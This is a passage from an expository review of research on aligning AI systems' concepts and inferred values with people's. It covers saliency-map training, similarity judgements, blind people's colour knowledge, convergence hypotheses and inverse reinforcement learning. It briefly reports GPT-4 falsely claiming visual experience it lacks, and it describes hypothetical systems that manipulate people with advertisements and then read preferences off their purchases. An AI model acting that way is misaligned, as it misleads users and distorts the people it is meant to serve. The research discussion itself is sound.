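The network's map is again its gradient for each pixel, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for differences between the network's map and the human map. Suppose a network's map has 2 for a sofa and 0 for the head of the cat sitting on it, while the human map has 0 and 2. The penalty is 4 + 4 = 8. To reduce it, training must make the network's answer depend less on the sofa and more on the head. The method compares the maps at several levels of blur, so it corrects broad differences as well as fine ones. It puts both maps on the same scale before comparing them, so making the network's whole map stronger doesn't reduce the penalty.

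Fel and colleagues measured networks' agreement with people as a percentage of people's agreement with each other. The best of 84 ordinary networks reached 38%. Training with the harmonizer raised a vision transformer's agreement from 28.7% to 72.6% and improved its accuracy on ImageNet by 4%. Agreement also rose for the three other networks they trained this way, though one gained almost nothing in accuracy. So a network doesn't have to give up accuracy to use the parts of a picture that people use.

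We would expect training on human maps to make a network's maps more human, so a better test is whether anything else changes. The researchers showed 199 people photographs in which between 1% and 100% of the most telling pixels were visible, and gave them about half a second to decide whether there was an animal. As more pixels appeared, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, while the ordinary transformer needed more of the picture. This is encouraging, but other people had picked the visible pixels in a similar game, which gives an advantage to a network trained to rely on such pixels.

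The maps still don't show which features a network uses. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), a follow-up that applied the harmonizer to six networks, calls it a partial solution.

### Teaching a network what people find alike

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained networks on how people group things. They started from the same 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements that Mehta and Bonner used only for testing. These cover just 1,854 pictures, too few to retrain a large network safely, so the researchers used them to build a teacher:

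1. They took a large network that was already trained and adjusted its codes to predict which picture people would choose, and how sure they would be.
2. They used this teacher to sort ImageNet's photographs into 500 clusters, then drew ten million sets of three. Usually two photographs came from one cluster and the third from another.
3. The teacher gave a probability for each possible answer.
4. They trained other networks to give the same probabilities.

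The probabilities come from how similar the codes are. For a dog, a fish and an orchid:

P(orchid is the odd one out) = exp(s(dog, fish)) / [exp(s(dog, fish)) + exp(s(dog, orchid)) + exp(s(fish, orchid))]

If the similarity is 2 between the dog and the fish, and 1 and 0 for the two pairs that include the orchid, the probability of choosing the orchid as the odd one out is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.4 / (7.4 + 2.7 + 1) = 67%. A network that gives the orchid only 20% can improve by moving the dog and the fish closer together or by moving the orchid away from them.

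The teacher predicted 61.7% of human choices. Because people disagree with each other, no system could predict more than about 67%. The adjustment in the first step can only stretch, turn and shift the network's codes, so the network must already have contained most of the information needed to group things as people do, but weighted it wrongly.

The researchers then collected new judgements to see where networks and people disagreed. The table shows the range of scores across several networks. Guessing would score 33%.

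| The three pictures | Before | After | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three very different things | 36% to 57% | 66% to 69% | 62% |
| Three things of the same kind | 46% to 63% | 59% to 63% | 66% |
| Two of one kind and one of another | 70% to 94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before the extra training, the networks were worst at broad comparisons, such as whether a dog goes with a fish or a flower, and they improved most on these. They could score higher than people because the correct answer was whichever one most people chose, and a typical person doesn't always agree with the majority.

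After training, the networks were also uncertain about the same questions as people. Before training, a network's uncertainty about the broad comparisons was almost uncorrelated with how long people took to answer. Afterwards the correlation was about 0.5, although the training data didn't include response times.

Before the training, one of the networks placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, probably because of their colour, texture or background. Afterwards it placed them with other animals. The training also helped networks learn from very few examples. When the researchers gave four networks one labelled example of each category in ten collections of photographs, accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 cases. All the networks improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on a set of photographs that people find easy but networks tend to get wrong.

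Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that a perfect match with people may not be desirable, because human judgements contain mistakes and contradictions. People from different cultures may also group things differently, but the training uses a single average.

Networks trained on Ecoset, a collection of photographs meant to be closer to what people see in everyday life, had severe difficulty matching the human judgements. A network trained on ordinary internet pictures plus human guidance did much better, so humanlike inputs are not necessary for this kind of match either. But such guidance gives the machine the results of human learning. Children come to group lizards with dogs without ever receiving a map of the pixels that adults find informative, or ten million sets of three pictures with the answers attached.

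Lu and colleagues also used Ecoset, and their diet produced a nearly human shape bias. Neither study tested whether a network trained on the diet would do better at the odd-one-out task. It might not, because using shape to recognise things doesn't settle which things belong together. A network that relied on shape alone could group a snake with a garden hose and pick a tortoise as the odd one out.

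## Do learners with different inputs reach the same concepts anyway?

Visual input closer to what humans see, and guidance from people, can make networks see and group things more as people do. But human inputs may not be necessary for human concepts. If learners with very different senses end up with the same concepts, the structure of the world may explain some of what proponents of the sufficiency claim attribute to the senses. People blind from birth offer one test of this, and language models that learn only from text offer a more extreme one.

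### What blind people know about appearance

Locke thought a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow but might take "yellow" to mean their texture. In the National Eye Institute's *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021), the neuroscientist Marina Bedny describes the intuition, which goes back to Locke, that blind people can learn such facts without deeply understanding colour.

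*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) tested 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people. Each person sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put both in the same pile, then measured the rank correlation of these shares between groups.

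| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | One sighted person with sighted group | One blind person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Groups agree better than individuals because averaging cancels out personal quirks. The two groups agreed well on shape and texture but not on colour.

We'd expect the opposite if blind people learned about appearance mainly from descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest of the three to put into words and shape the hardest. Kim and colleagues argue that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings. The blind participants treated bats as having the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. But knowing that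 a polar bear is a bear doesn't help anyone guess that it is white.

Blind people also missed some finer distinctions. When sorting by shape, only sighted people separated gorillas, bears and sloths from other four-legged animals such as pigs and sheep. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) notes that both groups ranked elephants as larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people ranked bears as larger than cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) also found that blind and sighted people's concepts differed most for animals and less for things people can handle.

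Blind people know a lot about how colour works, even when they don't know the colour of a particular thing. In a 2021 study by Bedny's group, only about half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while all the sighted ones did. But both groups made the same judgements about whether two things of one kind would share a colour, for example that two strawberries probably would but two cars might not. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that this held even for completely new objects, when participants knew only the object's category.

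Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. On average, a blind person's estimates correlated 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, and a sighted person's estimates correlated 0.72. Both groups gave higher estimates for objects whose function depends on having more colours. When asked why fairy-tale books are colourful, one blind participant said that colours grab a child's attention, and one sighted participant said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful.

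Blind people even share some apparently arbitrary colour associations with sighted people. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many people blind from birth link colours with adjectives much as sighted people do, such as red with hot and blue with cold. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also think red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

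So sight isn't necessary for most of what people know about appearance. But the blind participants in these studies still had human brains, could touch and hear, and had spent their lives among sighted people who talk about what they see. Their brains may supply some of the structure of their concepts. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2025) reports that blind people's brains respond distinctively to words for living things, as sighted people's do, although the two groups disagree about which birds are alike. The shared concepts could come from the world, the brain or language, and these experiments can't separate the three.

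Another question is whether concepts learned through one sense carry over to another. In 1688, William Molyneux asked Locke whether a blind person who knew a cube and a sphere by touch could tell them apart by sight alone on first seeing them. Richard Held, who ran the kitten experiment, tested this with colleagues in 2011 on five children in India who had just gained sight through surgery. The children could match objects by touch alone or by sight alone, but did little better than guessing when they had to recognise by sight an object they had only touched. Those the researchers retested improved greatly within days or weeks. The children needed some visual experience, but far less than a baby has before it recognises much.

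### Concepts from text alone

A language model trained only on text has no senses or human brain, but it learns from text written by people who have both. Hauptman and colleagues gave their colour task to a text-only version of GPT-4. Its estimates correlated 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted individuals, somewhat lower than people's agreement with each other. It also gave more colours to fairy-tale books than to manuals. Its explanation for the manuals began with "Most I've seen", which claims visual experience the model did not have.

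For a stricter comparison, the researchers measured how much the two objects in each pair differed in colour and checked whether groups agreed on which differences were large. GPT-4's agreement was 0.60 with blind people but only 0.23 with sighted people, which could be due to chance. This fits the idea that sighted people learn some of what they know about colour by looking, and that text conveys this knowledge poorly.

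Text can also mislead. People rarely write that a banana is yellow, because everyone knows it, but they may well mention that one is green. Hauptman and colleagues note that smaller language models sometimes call bananas green for this reason, a mistake blind people don't seem to make. Larger models get even unusual colours right, such as pink for axolotls.

In the broadest test, Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared ratings of about 4,400 words by humans and language models. Some scales had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is. Others covered how much people experience the thing a word refers to through each sense, or by moving a particular part of the body. According to *The Grounding Gap* (2026), models matched people closely on the first kind of scale and less well on the sensory and motor ones. *Does Conceptual Representation Require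 Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the 2025 study, calls the sensorimotor knowledge that models get from language alone "impoverished".

Models also trained on images came closer to people on features related to vision. But the 2023 version found no simple relationship between the amount of sensory training and how humanlike a model's ratings were, and suggested that partial access to the senses might be enough. Models trained on images also tend to differ from text-only models in size and in other ways, so it's hard to attribute the improvement to images alone. In 2024, Raja Marjieh and colleagues found that language models could predict much of how similar people judge colours, sounds and tastes to be, and that adding image training didn't particularly improve the models' visual judgements.

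The close match on abstract features may not hold on a different task. *The Grounding Gap* repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept instead of rating it. The answers of 21 models differed greatly and consistently from people's in how they tied abstract concepts to bodily sensations, feelings and social life. Yet two of the models had internal features related to these things. These models may have learned more about human experience than they use when listing properties, which is the readout problem again.

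### One reality behind pictures and words?

Text-trained models may recover so much because pictures and sentences are both records of the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If a strong form of the hypothesis were true, it would nearly supply the premise the sufficiency argument lacks, that every reasonably powerful learner extracts the same thing. It would also make matching human inputs less important, since other inputs would lead to the same model.

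Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further.

They also show mathematically how it could happen in an idealised world. The argument covers networks that learn, as the chick-study networks did, to give similar codes to things that occur close together. With enough data, the similarity between the codes for *a* and *b* approaches this quantity, plus a constant:

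log { P(a and b occur together) / [P(a) × P(b)] }

Suppose it rains in 10% of scenes, umbrellas are open in 10%, and both happen in 5%. The fraction is 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 5, and its natural logarithm is about 1.6. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, the pictures occur together as often as the events do, and so do the sentences. A network trained on either the pictures or the sentences will therefore arrive at 1.6.

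Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not capture a total solar eclipse. The proof also assumes that both networks have the same kind of objective, so it doesn't show that the world alone determines what they learn. But its prediction holds up well for colour. Huh and colleagues calculated which colours occur together in photographs and compared this with how language models represent colour words. Both gave roughly the arrangement that people perceive, with orange between red and yellow.

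To measure convergence more generally, they took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model coded the pictures and a language model coded the captions. For each picture, they found the ten others with the most similar codes, did the same for its caption, and counted the overlap:

score = average of (neighbours in both lists / 10)

If a lighthouse picture's ten neighbours and its caption's ten neighbours have two items in common, the lighthouse scores 0.2. Better language models scored higher, and the best pairs of models reached 0.16. Guessing would give about 0.01, so the overlap was real, but even the best pairs shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

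### What the re-tests found

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from the size of the models. Larger models use longer codes, up to 8,192 numbers per item in this test. If we gave 1,024 items random codes that long, every item would be about equally far from every other. Two sets of random codes would then have much the same overall layout, which would score as agreement on some measures. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, which improves by chance when there are more layers to compare.

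They corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures. They recalculated the best match 200 times and found the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceeded. The corrected score is how far the real score rises above this threshold, as a share of the most it could:

corrected score = (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

With a real score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, the corrected score is 0.17. On one common measure of overall layout, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, but for shared neighbours the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models become more alike in which things are neighbours but not in how far apart things are.

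In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even nearest neighbours are necessarily similar. Among 1,024 very different items, ten neighbours make up about 1% of the set, so a model may pick a poor match because there is nothing better. When the researchers searched among 15 million items instead, the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more to choose from, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to one of another car in the same pose, while a language model might match the caption to one about the same make of car.

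The larger search would be harder for any two models that weren't identical, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When the researchers widened the neighbourhood to 1% of the larger set, the agreement between vision and language models held steady. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but organise much of the detail differently.

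Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing description doesn't explain the whole gap. Recent language models also stopped becoming more like vision models as they improved on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, although the trend partly continued for some older language tests.

However, when Koepke and colleagues compared how models order photographs within a single category, language models agreed with vision models 77% to 85% as much as vision models agreed with each other. For differences between whole categories, the figure works out at about 84%, so the models do share some detail. All these comparisons are between models, and it isn't clear how well two people would agree about a photograph's nearest neighbours among 15 million.

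Two models may count as similar by some standards but not others. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that we should describe what models share by listing the standards of agreement they meet, and that training determines which standards they meet reliably. In one simple kind of network, the training procedure determines whether the distances between items are the same from one run to the next.

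### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The researcher John Wentworth also argues for convergence, but starts from physics instead of from networks. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but we need little more than its angle of rotation to predict how it will affect the rest of a machine. Similarly, we can predict a planet's orbit by treating its star as a point with a mass. The effects of most of a thing's details fade into noise a short distance away, and the few details whose effects don't fade are useful for predicting almost everything else.

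Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts. First, only a small fraction of the information in a system matters far away from it. Second, many kinds of learner will come to use roughly the same summaries of the system. Third, these are the summaries people use in everyday thought and language. Some researchers hope that they include human values, or at least the things people value.

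*Natural Latents: The Concepts* illustrates such a summary with an example. Alice draws random green and purple lines on a sheet of paper. Bob gets a copy with only the green lines and adds purple lines of his own. To predict Bob's picture from Alice's, someone needs to remember only the green lines.

The green lines have two special properties. Once we know them, Alice's picture tells us nothing more about Bob's. And we can read them off either picture alone. These properties are what make translation between two learners possible. Suppose one learner has a summary S with the first property, and another has a summary T with the second:

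1. T can be worked out from Alice's picture alone, and also from Bob's alone.
2. Once we know S, the two pictures are independent of each other.
3. So, once we know S, T worked out from one picture must be independent of T worked out from the other.
4. But these are the same T, and something can be independent of itself only if it can't vary. Knowing S therefore fixes T.

If both learners' summaries have both properties, each summary determines the other, so the learners can translate between them even if their internal workings have nothing in common. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions guarantee translation.

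The theorem assumes that two learners already make the same predictions about the same observations. That is a large assumption here, because learners with different senses don't observe the same things. The theorem also doesn't show that a learner will use the natural summary when a cruder one is good enough. For example, Glymour's frog lives in much the same world as his daughter but seems to manage with two categories.

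Wentworth accepts that concepts depend on data. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but he expects them to recognise it as a distinct kind of thing soon after they do. Children's word learning is a good argument for his view. A child can often learn what a word means from a few examples, which would be impossible if she had to consider every possible way of grouping things, so she must already have a fairly short list of candidate meanings. But that list could come from inherited biases as well as from the world.

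Vision networks provide some support too. Different networks repeatedly learn to detect edges in their early layers, and some contain single units that respond to trees. But many networks rely on texture far more than people do, and the most accurate ones have become less like people in which parts of a picture they use. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) set out proofs of several of Wentworth's results but criticised the progress of the research, including how few experiments it had produced.

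People chose the data, which is a problem for both hypotheses. They point cameras at faces, dogs and cakes, usually from eye level, and write captions about what interests them. Models trained on pictures and models trained on text may agree because both learned from human choices about what deserves attention. A more convincing test would train a model on data that people hadn't selected, such as years of continuous sonar recordings from the sea floor, and check whether it separates fish from rocks.

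### Do similar representations mean shared concepts?

A very high similarity score could hide an important difference in concepts, because the score is an average. Suppose two models code 10,000 pictures, mostly ordinary photographs of animals. They choose the same neighbours for 9,900 pictures and share none for the other 100, so the score is 0.99. If those 100 are the only pictures of statues, toys and drawings, the models may disagree about whether a bronze cat belongs with cats or with other bronzes.

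*Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) points out that earlier evidence of convergence came from whole groups of pictures, while models' agreement can vary from one picture to the next. It measures how much vision models disagree about each picture, and uses this to choose pictures on which vision and language models will agree more or less. Researchers could use the same approach to look for cases where two models' concepts differ.

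The test pictures may also leave out the cases on which two systems would disagree. Ordinary photographs don't include the strange patterns that a network classifies as a bear, so two systems could agree on every photograph in a collection and still differ greatly in what else they would classify as a bear.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure isn't enough to show that two models represent the same thing. A map of how often certain words occur together could have the same layout as a map of the things those words name. To tell which map a model has, we need to know what the model uses it for. The paper suggests studying representations through the tasks they serve.

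A low score can also be misleading. A blind person who doesn't know that polar bears are white will put them in a different colour pile than a sighted person would. But both mean the same animal by "polar bear", and the blind person can learn its colour from a single sentence.

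## Can a machine read human values off human behaviour?

Two people can mean the same animal by "polar bear" and still disagree about whether polar bears are worth protecting. So a machine with human concepts would still have to learn what people value. No sensor detects values, so the machine would have to infer them, most obviously from what people do.

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what they do. It represents what they want as a reward, a number that measures how good each outcome is. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and finds behaviour that earns it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that engineers want the inverse method because the right reward isn't always obvious. In chess it is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but it is much less clear what reward would train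 a robot to clean a table. They also describe the largest published use they know of, in which researchers inferred travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills and scenery from 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%.

So the method can work on a large scale, but its results depend on the assumption it has to make about how people turn wants into actions.

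### A woman, a wall and a gap

Suppose a woman walks to a café every morning, and a wall stands in her way. Walking through a gap in the wall would take 2 minutes, but she hasn't noticed the gap, so she walks round the end of the wall, which takes 6.

Most versions of the method assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they usually choose the better option but sometimes slip. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses the standard formula, which for a choice between routes is:

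P(route) = exp(β × reward of route) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all routes

Here β measures how reliably she picks the better route. Suppose β is 1 and each minute of walking subtracts one point, so the gap scores −2 and the long way −6. A woman who knew about the gap and cared only about time would take the long way on just 1.8% of trips.

An observer who assumes that she saw the gap needs another explanation. Suppose the only one the observer considers is that she dislikes the gap as much as 8 extra minutes of walking. The gap is then worth −10, and she would go round 98.2% of the time. If the observer starts out thinking there is a 5% chance of this dislike, seeing her go round once raises it to 74%, and a second time raises it to 99.4%. A machine that used this false conclusion to guide her would take her the long way every day.

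Now suppose the observer also thinks there is a 30% chance that she hasn't noticed the gap and so knows only the long way.

| Dislikes the gap? | Noticed it? | Probability before the walk | Chance she goes round | Probability after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 66.5% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 3.5% | 98.2% | 9.9% |
| No | No | 28.5% | 100% | 82.3% |
| Yes | No | 1.5% | 100% | 4.3% |

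The chance that she dislikes the gap is now only 14%. Ten identical walks would leave it at about 13%, so watching her repeat the walk hardly helps. The observer would learn much more on a morning when someone walked through the gap in front of her.

### Modelling what a person thinks is there

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, turned this idea into a general method. They describe a task by the situations a person can be in, the actions available, a rule T that gives the result of each action, and a reward R. The standard method assumes that the person plans with the true T:

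P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R, T) × P(R)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Rane and colleagues replace T with T̃, the person's own simplified picture of the task, and infer it together with the reward:

P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

In the wall example, stepping into the gap takes her through the wall under T, but under T̃ the wall is solid. The table above shows this calculation for two possible rewards and two possible pictures.

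They also give an upper limit on how far apart the two methods' results can be:

difference ≤ [γ × largest reward / (1 − γ)²] × (largest mismatch between T and T̃)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The mismatch is 0 if the person is right about what every action does, and 2 if she is completely wrong about one of them. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the limit by 110, so a small misunderstanding could matter a lot to someone who plans far ahead. For a complete misunderstanding like the wall, though, the limit isn't informative, because when γ is 0.9 it is 180 times the largest reward, while the total rewards of any two plans can differ by at most 20 times that reward.

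Rane and colleagues therefore also ran simulations. Imagine that Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through unlocked buildings. If she doesn't realise they are unlocked, she settles for fast food. The researchers built three mazes like this, with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks that had passable notches. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but didn't know about the notches. She went to pink in the one maze where she could reach it without them, and to yellow in the other two. The standard method inferred with confidence that she preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred that she preferred pink.

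A hundred people then watched replays of the same paths and judged which goal each walker preferred. Between 98% and 99% were right in the three easier cases, and 70% in the hardest. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each is based on only four cases. The instructions also told people that the notches were hard to see, that walkers might not pay attention to them, and that each walker would choose a preferred goal that seemed accessible. So the experiment shows that most people can work out what someone else has missed when prompted to consider it, but not how often they would consider it unprompted.

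Overlooking a gap is also a milder problem than lacking the concept of one. The same formula could cover both, but someone has to supply the list of pictures a person might have in mind. Rane and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, and acknowledge that this wouldn't work in real situations, which have countless features. A language model might help write the list. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes what someone might prefer, and the system then judges how well each possibility fits the person's movements between restaurants that may turn out to be closed.

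Some habits of attention are hard to infer even with a complete list of the possible habits. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who tended to overlook different things, and tried to infer each driver's tendencies from 125 short drives. They could estimate a tendency to ignore traffic cones fairly well, but did worse with parked cars, because hitting one carried such a high penalty that drivers noticed them regardless of their tendencies.

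The opposite error occurs when the person knows more than the observer. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that medical records may leave out things a doctor could observe, which can make good decisions look bad. In the wall example, the woman might be able to see broken glass in the gap when the machine can't. Matching the machine's inputs to hers would fix this. It would help less if she hadn't noticed the gap, because video from a head-mounted camera could show that the gap was in view but not whether she noticed it.

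People also learn. If she discovers the gap in the third week and starts using it, a machine that assumes fixed habits may infer that her tastes have changed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to model people's mistakes assumed fixed habits.

### Every goal fits

All these methods improve the inference by considering more explanations of what a person does. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that if we allow every explanation, we can learn nothing about what someone wants from their behaviour alone.

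They split a person into a reward R and a planner p, which turns what she wants into what she does, so that p(R) is her behaviour. They also assume that the machine already knows what she would do in every possible situation. Suppose it knows that the woman will go round the wall until someone mentions the gap, and will use the gap from then on. This rules out the simple theory that she dislikes the gap. But all of these explanations still fit:

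| What she wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| To save time | Sensibly, though she overlooks things |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed rule: go round until someone mentions the gap, then use it |
| To do exactly what that rule requires | Perfectly |
| To waste time | Backwards: of the routes she knows, she takes the one that wastes least |

Any reward fits any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. A single picture of a cat in elephant skin could distinguish the shape rule from the texture rule, but no observation can distinguish the explanations in the table, because they all make the same predictions.

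The explanations still matter because a machine would act differently on each. It would tell her about the gap if it thought she wanted to save time, and keep quiet if it thought she wanted to waste it. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short essay about the result, gives a more realistic case. We might want a machine to work out that someone who drinks a lot of coffee would rather drink less. But it could equally infer that people want heroin, since those who try it behave as if they do, and that everyone else is making a mistake by avoiding it.

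Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something:

1. Any planner and reward that fit will produce the behaviour once we apply the planner to the reward. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
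2. "She wants nothing and follows the rule" adds only a few symbols to a program for the behaviour. It is therefore close to the simplest pair possible.
3. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds little more than two minus signs. So wanting to waste time and planning backwards is about as simple as wanting to save time and planning forwards.

They also conjecture that the right explanation is more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to include which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. But a complicated explanation can still be the simplest one that produces the behaviour, especially if something like wants and plans really does guide what people do. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the reversed explanation is still about as simple as the right one.

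A critic could object that the argument would also count against physics, which has rival theories of this kind too. The essay describes one in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, so no experiment could refute it without also refuting general relativity. But a physicist who believed in the angels would make the same predictions, so the mistake would be harmless, whereas a machine that pursued the wrong goal could do a great deal of harm.

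The problem gets worse if the machine can influence the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they like the products.

### Assumptions, questions and looking inside

People face the same problem, yet they judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, and suggest building some of these into machines. One might be that people rarely do the opposite of what would achieve their goals. In the terms used for vision, such an assumption would be an inductive bias for interpreting behaviour.

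Finding the right assumptions is harder than banning the silly explanations in the table, because a mixture could replace them, using one silly explanation for half of all situations and another for the rest. People's assumptions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and another study in which the order of the questions affected what people said about their own values. So engineers would have to decide whose assumptions to use.

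A machine could also ask. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* requests explanations about the parts of a task that people's demonstrations leave unclear. In the wall example, asking "Did you see the gap?" would settle the question in seconds. The machine would need to assume only that people usually mean what they say, which most of us would accept. It would need that assumption because the woman's answer is formally just more behaviour, and a woman who did everything backwards would say the same words.

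The process that leads to a choice is another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, with a strong hand, and deciding to match his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is better. The two goals are opposites here, but they lead to the same choice. If her mind were a program we could read, we could check whether she had used the cards or Bob's confidence. But we would first have to solve the readout problem of finding which part of the program represented the cards.

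Machines may still be able to learn what people want, but a record of human behaviour, however complete, is not enough by itself.

### Do humanlike similarity judgements help?

If inferring values from behaviour requires assumptions, humanlike concepts might supply a few of them. A child who gets into trouble for stealing sweets doesn't need a separate lesson about stealing toys, because she already thinks of the two as similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether this kind of generalisation helps machines.

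The researchers wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. Two hundred people judged how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness, with 20 people per scale. The researchers also collected similarity judgements from 20 language models. The correlations between the models' judgements and people's ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the best match was modest.

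A simple learning agent then used each set of similarity judgements to estimate the ratings of actions from those of similar ones. Suppose stealing the quarter is rated 10 and paying for a coffee 70, and the agent has to estimate the rating for refusing to pay the taxi driver. In a simplified version, it takes an average of the two ratings, weighted by similarity. If the refusal is judged to be mostly like stealing, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate is 22. If similarity is judged by wording, the refusal might seem closer to paying for a coffee, and weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would give an estimate of 52. The higher estimate would make the agent more likely to try refusing to pay.

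The agents practised on 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps. At each step they chose one of ten actions and received a score close to its average human rating. They then faced the other 25 actions without further learning. The researchers counted any choice rated below 50 as bad.

On the morality scale, agents with more humanlike similarity judgements did better on the new actions. The correlation was 0.63 with the average rating of their choices and −0.69 with the number of bad ones. A comparison with an agent that judged similarity only by the length of the descriptions shows how large the effect can be:

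| Source of similarity judgements | Average rating, practice | Bad choices, practice | Average rating, new actions | Bad choices, new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 38 | 71 | 18 |
| Length of description | 44 | 594 | 52 | 438 |

When the researchers instead rewarded agents for choosing long descriptions, the agent that judged by length did better. Human similarity judgements therefore aren't better for every task.

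The evidence about safety during learning is more mixed. Among the agents that used language models' judgements, those with more humanlike judgements made slightly more bad moral choices, with a correlation of 0.14. The same was true for compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues found that these agents chose more actions rated just below 50, the cutoff for a bad choice, but far fewer of the worst ones, so the cutoff hid an improvement. This explanation is reasonable, but they looked for it after seeing the result.

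The claim about speed comes mostly from simulations, in which agents with better similarity judgements needed fewer steps to learn. The researchers calculated the ideal similarities from the morality scores themselves, so an agent whose judgements matched the ideal perfectly had already received much of the answer. Human similarity judgements may have a milder version of this problem. People might call stealing and refusing to pay similar partly because both are wrong, in which case their judgements already include some information about values.

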